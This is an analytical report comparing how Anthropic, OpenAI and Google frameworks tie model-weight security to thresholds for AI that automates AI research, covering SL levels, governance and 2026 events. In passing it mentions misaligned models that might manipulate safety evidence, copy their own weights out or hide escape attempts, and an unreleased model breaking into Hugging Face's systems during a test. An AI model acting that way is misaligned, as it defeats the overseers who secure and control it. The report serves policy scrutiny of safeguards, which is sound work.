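| Theft of weights | Complete research projects on "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly in line with SL4, so that theft would not significantly help even a team backed by a leading state to cause a catastrophe |
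| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | Controls that prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on use |
| Misuse by customers | Become better at finding jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bounty programmes | Safeguards that well-resourced attackers are unlikely to bypass reliably |
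| Misaligned models | Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's inner workings | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, allowing for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence |

Of the entries on theft, SL4 describes how well a company should protect its weights, while a research project can succeed without making them safer. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. That minimum covers its most powerful models, but the plan for automated research does not add a higher one.

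The standard Anthropic once required of itself did not cover sophisticated insiders, but its advice to the industry now covers a company's most privileged insiders. Anthropic's own plan lies between the two, because its logs can reveal what an insider is doing but do not necessarily stop it.

The SL4 recommendation is also conditional, because Anthropic would set the level according to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so the necessary level could fall if the most capable rivals joined.

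Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its existing protections, but no longer uses them to specify future ones. It found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks for a strong argument that the remaining risk is low. It recognises that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide.

Crossing the AI research threshold still has some firm consequences. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. When a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly unredacted version if the public one omits information an outside expert would need to judge the risk. Anthropic must also discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already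 create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

These duties concern disclosure and approval. Anthropic has promised to follow its recommendations for the security level itself only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

### Security goals and progress

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. They are not hard commitments. Anthropic reports in public on whether it has met them, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported the following position on the goals most relevant to weight security:

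| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a strong majority of a list of security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Under way, with data centre and platform security added |
| Record all critical AI development centrally and use AI to analyse the records | 1 January 2027 | Under way |
| Build a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security | 30 September 2026, postponed from 15 May | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
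| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved |

Anthropic calls the two prototypes "moonshot" projects. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the original goal in February was only to launch such projects by April. One candidate was a study of using confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, throughout model development. Anthropic chose the other two projects instead.

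The research environment tests what work would be like on networks with no outside connection. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase to put more people on the general security improvements. It was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it was more positive. It had run workloads in prototype environments to see how much they would reduce productivity, drawn up an inventory of the necessary controls, and begun to put those controls into production. It also planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". The Roadmap does not give a figure for the lost productivity, one of the main things a company would need to know before adopting such measures.

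The other project addresses tampering more than theft. An attacker who secretly altered a model could make it serve the attacker's aims while Anthropic kept relying on it. The project's prototype checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal model traffic, and the signatures caught one harmless error.

In the same Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027. Because attackers look for the weakest point, as Anthropic emphasises, work on that goal may do more to protect the weights than either prototype.

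### Whether Anthropic has met the threshold

During 2026, Anthropic's assessments went from confident to doubtful, and it then found that it had met the threshold. Its February Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR reviewed that argument with access to additional private material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

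In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. The model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and did not meet the test for acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the August Risk Report's estimate that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

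METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

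METR published a broader study on the same day in November, which found, according to AP (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not establish whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the policy compares progress with what would have happened without much help from AI, which may differ from last year's pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless concluded from the study that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential evidence.

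Outsiders cannot easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the documents for its stock market listing to state, as Zinner reports, that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the acceleration test concerns the company's rate of progress, including progress it expects. Anthropic can therefore meet the test before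 any single model does.

Such a finding would have had greater consequences under version 2.2. Its AI R&D-5 threshold also concerned dramatic acceleration, and crossing it would have required at least ASL-4 security. The definitions differ, so the November finding does not prove that Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold. The current policy, however, allowed Anthropic to respond that it was still "evaluating the implications", with more reports to follow.

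Anthropic's public documents contain much less about how well it protects its weights now. The Roadmap states that the ASL-3 protections are still in place and that Anthropic hopes and expects them to defeat most theft attempts, though it cannot promise how well they will work against future attackers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers model weight security in an appendix on monitoring, among measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. This coverage is more relevant to a model that tries to copy itself out than to theft by a foreign intelligence service.

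### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning the old structure. Capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards, and acting alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

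Anthropic could have kept the old rule by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

To show how hard the higher security levels could be to reach, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4, which is the level Anthropic recommends and which RAND did not describe as impossible.

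The main objection is that Anthropic has replaced a binding trigger with goals it can revise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi sees "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about decisions to release models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself whether the argument is good.

Goals may be less effective than the old structure at making developers work urgently on safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, describes forcing that urgency as one aim of the old structure. If a company is not allowed to keep a powerful model until its security is ready, every team that wants the model has a reason to help, whereas missing a Roadmap date causes only embarrassment. So far, Anthropic has postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months and met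 its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early.

One argument for the change is that the old trigger was less binding than it looked. Anthropic could always rewrite its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The insider footnote shows how easily it could narrow a standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not fulfil. GovAI also values the extra transparency, but warns that the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

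This defence justifies dropping a promise that Anthropic could not keep, but it doesn't explain why the company set no intermediate level. Anthropic could have committed to SL3, or to ASL-3 with sophisticated insiders included, and stated how far that fell short of SL4. Outsiders would then have had a definite standard to check against when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic can still act when no rule requires it to, and version 3.1 made explicit that it may pause development whenever it sees fit. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), presented its recent voluntary actions as first steps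 that it hopes to formalise over time. A pause in releases gives the security team more time, but the weights of an unreleased model are still on the company's servers, where a thief could reach them.

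## OpenAI's security controls for self-improving AI

If one of OpenAI's models can fully automate AI research, the company must halt further development until it has specified what security such a model needs. It has yet to publish that standard. Google and Anthropic have dropped rules of this kind. For a model that speeds up its researchers' work but can't replace them, OpenAI requires a list of security controls. Its chief executive decides, on the advice of an internal group, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

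OpenAI does not use RAND's levels in either case, and it does not specify which attackers its security should stop. It also requires the same controls for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its recent models already need the controls for those reasons, so reaching the lower AI research threshold would not by itself require OpenAI to improve its weight security.

### The case for judging results

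OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's safety framework, dated 15 April 2025. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI chooses and checks those safeguards in five steps:

1. Staff identify the plausible ways in which a model could lead to severe harm.
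2. For each one, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether these work, and set a minimum result.
3. They describe the safeguards, the evidence for them and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

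OpenAI uses a similar method for security, based on the ways in which an attacker might get in.

There is a good case for this approach, because a team that has to show that theft is unlikely must look for weaknesses that no list of measures includes. The team could still use RAND's lists as a guide.

An internal group can also consider evidence that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report on a model released in September 2026, leaves out details of the company's safeguards that might help attackers, but the Safety Advisory Group had the full version.

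The drawback is that "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, considers version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but objects that OpenAI generally does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". RAND's levels also leave room for judgement, but they identify the attacker, so experts can disagree about something specific.

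### The two self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical.

A model reaches the High threshold if its effect on research is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI measures this against what the same researchers could do in 2024.

A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two tests is enough:

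- **Leading indicator:** the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. At the Critical pace, a step of that size might take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

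The lagging indicator is more specific than Google's threshold for acceleration, which gives no number or base years. It also seems far harder to reach than Anthropic's test, which requires a doubling, although the two companies measure progress differently. But by the time a model met it, OpenAI would have had several months of research at five times the old speed, and a thief could have copied the weights at any point. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman" or name a test for it.

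The two thresholds are also far apart. A model that tripled OpenAI's rate of progress but was not a superhuman researcher would still count only as High, so OpenAI would have to secure it only as well as a model that worked like a good assistant.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated self-improvement as part of "Model Autonomy", together with a model's ability to copy itself and to act for long periods without direction. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policies, OpenAI limited the deployment or further development of a model based on its risk level under that version. In version 2, OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and impossible to undo. It also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it had not used in practice.

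### What security a High model needs

OpenAI lists only security that meets its "High standard" as a safeguard for a model that reaches the High level in self-improvement. For a model at that level in biological and chemical weapons, it also lists safeguards against misuse. For cyberattacks, it lists security, safeguards against misuse and, if many people inside the company use the model, safeguards against misalignment.

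OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to have made significant progress on them at High. It warns that at Critical, new capabilities and risks would appear faster than its own oversight could handle. OpenAI does not explain what a thief could do with a High or Critical model, whereas Google bases its recommendations partly on this. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell from the framework how strong the security should be.

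An appendix sets out the controls in six groups:

| Group | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Map the routes that outside and inside attackers could take, and review them regularly |
| Layered defence | Combine physical security, separate networks and workloads, encryption and hardware-backed protection |
| Access | Give staff only the access their work requires, with multi-factor login, managed devices and logs |
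| Development and suppliers | Review and test code, have several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and vet suppliers |
| Operations | Keep staff on call at all hours, fix known flaws and run simulated attacks |
| Audits | Have outside auditors check the controls, and publish summaries of the results |

These are sound practices that most large technology companies would recognise. Several overlap with measures RAND recommends, but OpenAI commits to fewer specifics. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3 and four at SL4, while OpenAI asks for "multiple defensive barriers". OpenAI sets no limit on how many people may have access to the weights or how fast data may leave the machines that store them. It says only that it "may require" extra approval for access to a High model.

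Neither RAND nor its levels appear anywhere in the framework, although RAND had published them the year before. OpenAI refers instead to general standards for information security:

- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security
- SOC 2, a type of audit report on a company's controls
- NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of controls
- FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services

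Customers and auditors already know these standards, so compliance is fairly easy to verify. But the standards do not classify systems by the kind of attacker they should stop, so a company can pass an audit without showing that it could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI adds that AI-specific standards, which it calls "nascent", may also be useful.

Version 2 is inconsistent about when the controls must be in place. Where OpenAI defines the thresholds, it calls for "appropriate security controls" on a High model during development and other safeguards before deployment. Elsewhere, it mentions safeguards for High models only in connection with deployment, and safeguards during development only for Critical models. The timing matters because the weights could be stolen during development, long before the public can use the model. The stricter reading is more natural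 because it comes from the only passage that treats security separately from other safeguards.

All three of OpenAI's risk categories refer to the same appendix of security controls. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from September 2026, as High for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so both already require these controls. A future model that also reached High in self-improvement would need no additional ones. Google, by contrast, recommends more security for its lower AI research threshold than for any of its misuse thresholds.

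### The halt at Critical

OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote only that its approach would have to withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside or outside the company.

Read literally, this is the firmest rule in the three current frameworks, because OpenAI would have to stop until it had written the standard. Google can accept a model at its highest AI research threshold if it judges existing security adequate, and Anthropic can continue after publishing a report.

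OpenAI's rule for Critical models halts only their further development. OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending a halt, so it could adopt a modest one. A halt also does not protect weights that already exist. Anthropic's earlier policy was stronger in this respect because it covered storing a model as well as deploying it.

OpenAI has applied the rule once, after it found in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, which included better protection for the weights, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

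OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI therefore interpreted "halt" to mean that each piece of work could continue once it met the new controls. This fits the purpose of the rule, because the safeguards came before the work they were meant to protect, but it is less demanding than stopping all work until a standard is published. OpenAI designed those safeguards for one model and mainly for one danger, cyberattacks. They do not show how it would protect the weights of a model that could automate AI research, which a state might want for different reasons.

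### Who decides whether security is sufficient

The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership but cannot veto its decisions. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The chair makes the group's decisions, and the group then passes its advice to the leadership. The leadership may accept a risk against that advice or decide without the group, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

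The strongest check is OpenAI's board, which can reverse decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. Outside experts may give opinions, and third parties may test the safeguards, but only if OpenAI considers this warranted and suitable testers are available. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, provided that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's and other conditions are met.

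This arrangement depends heavily on the people who do the analysis. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the framework would let the company reorganise that work without outside approval. A fixed security level would also depend on internal staff, but outsiders would know what result to expect from them.

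### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how it meets new legal requirements in California's frontier AI law (Senate Bill 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The security chapter of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specify a security level or a class of attacker. It comes closest with measures against "insider threats", such as screening and training staff and monitoring for unusual activity. The chapter does not rank insiders by skill or mention criminal groups or foreign states.

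The chapter is more specific about weights than the older framework. For unreleased models, OpenAI lists encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, and a requirement that more than one person approve access. It also limits how fast staff can query the model's parameters and restricts outgoing connections from the environments where models run. Some of these measures resemble RAND's for SL3, which include interfaces that resist copying. The list omits encryption during use, one of RAND's measures for SL4, but OpenAI describes the list as incomplete.

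These protections have the advantage of applying whether or not a model has reached High, but the chapter does not require them to become stricter as a model becomes more capable.

In this document, OpenAI treats self-improvement as one possible cause of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It divides that risk into three tiers. At the highest, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide attempts to escape control. The tiers do not measure how much faster AI research has become, and OpenAI does not attach a security requirement to any of them.

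OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as the document it must follow under California's law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which in places goes beyond the law's requirements. Only the Preparedness Framework contains the self-improvement thresholds and the rule about halting development, so a regulator may find them harder to enforce.

### What the system cards report

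OpenAI publishes its findings about each major model in a system card. When it issued version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it said that none of its models was at Critical in any category. Since the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI has used five tests for self-improvement, which replaced older tests that models had largely solved or that contained unsolvable problems.

| Test | What the model has to do |
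|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real faults in OpenAI's own research experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model on one chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model within five hours on one chip |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems drawn from public competitions |

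The debugging test comes closest to the work of a research engineer. It consists of 41 problems that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold for High, a score it sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached that level.

Astra also did well at writing low-level code and beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small model. OpenAI cautioned that the small-model result does not show that Astra could design and run training at the scale of a leading model.

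Later in September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same system card and concluded that neither reached High in self-improvement.

OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on the whole company's research, which includes choosing good questions and waiting for experiments to finish. A model that can fix about three-quarters of such faults may not meet that definition, even if it might already seem like a capable assistant to many researchers. None of the five tests measures the effect on company-wide research directly. OpenAI's rules allow for this, since the Safety Advisory Group considers all the available evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation, but outsiders see little of the evidence that would settle a close case.

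### The planned rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

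OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, outlines the direction of the changes. The company wants one set of rules for training and deployment, built on monitoring, alignment and limits on what AI systems can reach. It acknowledged that rapid progress in its internal research had made this work more urgent. But the statement proposes no new threshold for self-improvement and no standard for protecting weights. Its security measures mainly isolate models and their code from the internet and from other internal networks. This isolation could also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out, though it would do less to stop an employee with legitimate access.

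In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, continues. OpenAI would like these documents to eventually become full safety cases, and it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would apply earlier than one tied to release, while a new model's weights are still being trained.

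OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, which leaves version 2 in force. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical for cyberattacks before that update.

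## One model judged under all three frameworks

A model that worked like a good research engineer would trigger security controls at OpenAI, but probably no security level at Google or Anthropic. If a model had doubled the pace of AI progress, Google would recommend SL3 and Anthropic roughly SL4, while OpenAI would require the same controls as for the engineer. These answers come from applying the current frameworks to three imaginary models, each developed by every company in turn:

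- The assistant does the work of a good mid-career research engineer, and every researcher in the company has one. People still choose the questions and judge the results.
- The accelerator has been at work in the company for a year, and AI progress there has doubled because of it. People still run the research.
- The replacement can do everything the company's research staff does, at about the same total cost. It has just finished training.

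We assume that none of the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, since those abilities would trigger other rules. The table lists the rules for AI research.

| Trigger | Security named | Link to RAND | Binding force | Exceptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | SL3 | Follows RAND's goals, not its lists of measures | Recommendation; Google must reach the level or judge its security adequate | Security matches that of similar models; benefits of open release outweigh the risks | An unnamed internal governance body |
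| Google, automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
| Anthropic, automated R&D: models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled, probably through automation | "Roughly in line with" SL4 | Approximate | Recommendation to the industry; binds Anthropic only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Lower level if the strongest rivals join a credible safety regime | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
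| OpenAI, High: the model has the effect of a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Six groups of controls, no level | None | Requirement | A rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Chief executive or a designated person, on advice; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, Critical: fully automated AI research | A standard that OpenAI has yet to publish | None | Requirement to halt further development | Same as for High | Same as for High |

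### The assistant

The assistant reaches OpenAI's High threshold almost by definition. OpenAI may continue developing the model, but it must put its High security controls in place, and on the stricter reading of the framework it must do so during development.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, was rated below High. OpenAI also rated both models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons, so they would have needed at least the High controls regardless of their self-improvement ratings.

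The weights of GPT-6.2 Astra probably have more protection than its self-improvement rating requires. In September, OpenAI released its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks and described extra security for that model and similar ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI took these steps because of the model's hacking ability, so a model that was only good at AI research might not get them.

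Under Google's framework, the assistant reaches the acceleration threshold only if overall AI progress has become substantially faster. Google gives no figure, so it is unclear whether a 30% increase would count. If it does not count, Google considers the risk acceptable and may continue development without meeting any particular level of weight security.

Under Google's framework, the assistant might still reach an alert threshold, which would call for a response plan, or the lower threshold for misalignment, for which Google names no security level.

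On the more natural reading of "any team", the assistant falls well short of Google's automation threshold. On the looser reading, it could reach the threshold by taking over the work of a single team that did almost nothing but engineering, and Google would then recommend SL4.

The assistant meets neither of Anthropic's tests for automated research, so neither test leads to a recommendation on weight security. It might well cross a separate Anthropic threshold, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. For these systems, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The supporting measures include code review and monitoring of the AI, but they don't specify a level of protection against weight theft.

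### The accelerator

OpenAI would almost certainly rate the accelerator High, and it would need the same controls as the assistant. A doubling falls well short of the fivefold speed-up in the test for Critical.

The choice of baseline could change this result. OpenAI compares the pace with 2024, so extra chips and staff might already have made the company 2.5 times as fast before the accelerator arrived. Doubling that pace would bring it to five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI requires the model to be "causing" the improvement, but does not explain how to separate the model's contribution from that of the extra chips.

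Google would probably place the accelerator at its lower threshold and recommend SL3. Version 2.0 of its framework used a doubling as its example, and a doubling would very likely still count as substantial. This is less certain if "historical rates" come to include years in which AI was already speeding up research, because the baseline would then be much higher. Development may continue once Google reaches SL3 or judges its existing security adequate.

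Anthropic compares progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. A company recovering from a slow year could therefore double that year's pace and still not reach the threshold.

If the accelerator meets all of Anthropic's conditions, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level above what Google recommends for the same doubled pace. This is partly because Anthropic has only one threshold for automated research, so it recommends the same security whether AI has doubled the pace or could replace every researcher. Google reserves SL4 for full automation.

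The higher recommendation does not mean Anthropic's weights would be safer. Unless one of its commitments about competitors applies, Anthropic may keep developing the accelerator with its present security, as long as it discusses in its next Risk Report whether it meets the recommendation.

### The replacement

The replacement is the clearest case for Google. Google's automation threshold depends on what a model can do, so it doesn't matter that nobody has used the replacement yet. Google recommends SL4. If its security is below that level and it cannot judge the security adequate on other grounds, the model fails the test for both further development and release. The framework does not explicitly require Google to pause, and it has no rule on what to do with weights the company already has.

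The replacement also meets Anthropic's threshold, because it could take over from all the research scientists and engineers at well under five times the cost. A model that cost four times as much as the staff would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's, which requires roughly comparable costs. OpenAI sets no limit on cost.

Whether Anthropic must then do anything about SL4 depends on its competitors. In an appendix, it describes three situations in which it makes a promise:

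- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work until it can.
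- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise a delay.

In a fourth situation, which is at least as plausible, several companies are close to automating research and one of them guards its weights poorly. Anthropic would then neither have a clear lead nor face only careful rivals, so it could continue without SL4. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The promise to match careful rivals also concerns their overall handling of risk, so Anthropic might satisfy it with weaker weight security if its other safeguards were better.

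Anthropic would still have to disclose more about the replacement. If it used the model internally and found significantly greater risks than those in its published analysis, it would have to publish a new one within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether development goes ahead, though in some cases the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

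OpenAI's framework gives no clear answer for the replacement. The model fits the description of Critical as "fully automated AI R&D" but may pass neither of the two tests for that level. It is only as good as the staff, so it is not clearly superhuman, and it is too new to have changed the pace of AI progress. Someone could still argue that thousands of copies working around the clock amount to a superhuman researcher.

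OpenAI must halt further development if the replacement is Critical, but may continue with the same controls as for the assistant if it is only High. The Safety Advisory Group would have to make a recommendation from all the available evidence, which may include few tests designed to determine whether the replacement is Critical. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but only evaluations for High in self-improvement.

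### How firmly each company is bound

OpenAI commits more firmly to security for the assistant than Google does for the replacement, even though OpenAI names no security level. Under its framework, OpenAI "will require" the listed practices, including regular outside audits and public summaries of the results. Outsiders would have grounds to complain if no summary ever appeared. But they could not tell whether Google had broken its rules by never reaching SL4, because Google might have judged lesser security adequate.

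OpenAI's duty is also easier to satisfy because it doesn't specify which attackers its controls must stop. The frameworks offer either a firm commitment to ordinary good security or a loose commitment to exceptional security. Outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks which company's weights are safer in practice.

The companies also respond differently when a competitor's security is weak. Google could accept weaker security for the replacement if a competitor's equally capable model were no better protected, and it would not have to announce this.

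OpenAI could relax its requirements too, but under stricter conditions. It would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct and conclude that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI applies this exception to both High and Critical models, but does not say whether the exception could end a halt before the Critical standard exists.

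Anthropic would have nothing to relax, because its promise to match its competitors is binding only if every company with an equally capable model is careful.

The companies can also change these rules themselves. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Google's internal governance bodies review its updates.

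The developers also check compliance differently. Google assesses its own adherence when it reviews its framework, at least once a year. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that it published its Risk Reports on time without considering whether anyone could steal the weights.

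California's law may add as little to Anthropic's research threshold as to OpenAI's. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and, like OpenAI, addresses the law's specific requirements in separate documents.

### Other developers

METR's comparison of twelve published frameworks partly supports these readings. Its newest edition, from December 2025, covers the OpenAI framework still in force and quotes the passage that requires security controls on High models during development. METR also counts all three companies among the eight with conditions for halting development. It based this on version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced, and version 3.0 of Google's. Google's version has no explicit duty to pause, so METR presumably counted its test of whether the risk is acceptable.

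Of the other nine developers, only Amazon, Microsoft and the coding start-up Magic list automated AI research among the dangers they cover. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, while Microsoft rates each dangerous capability from low to critical and uses the rating to choose its measures. Eight of the nine, including Meta and NVIDIA, have measures to secure weights, but most do not link those measures specifically to a model's ability to do AI research.

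## Outside ratings of the security targets

Outside raters have given the three companies middling or poor marks for safety, but few have looked directly at weight security for AI research thresholds. Only one scorecard has a criterion for how well a company should protect its weights once AI greatly speeds up research. No company scored above 5% on that criterion, and the scorecard's author stopped updating the site in September 2025.

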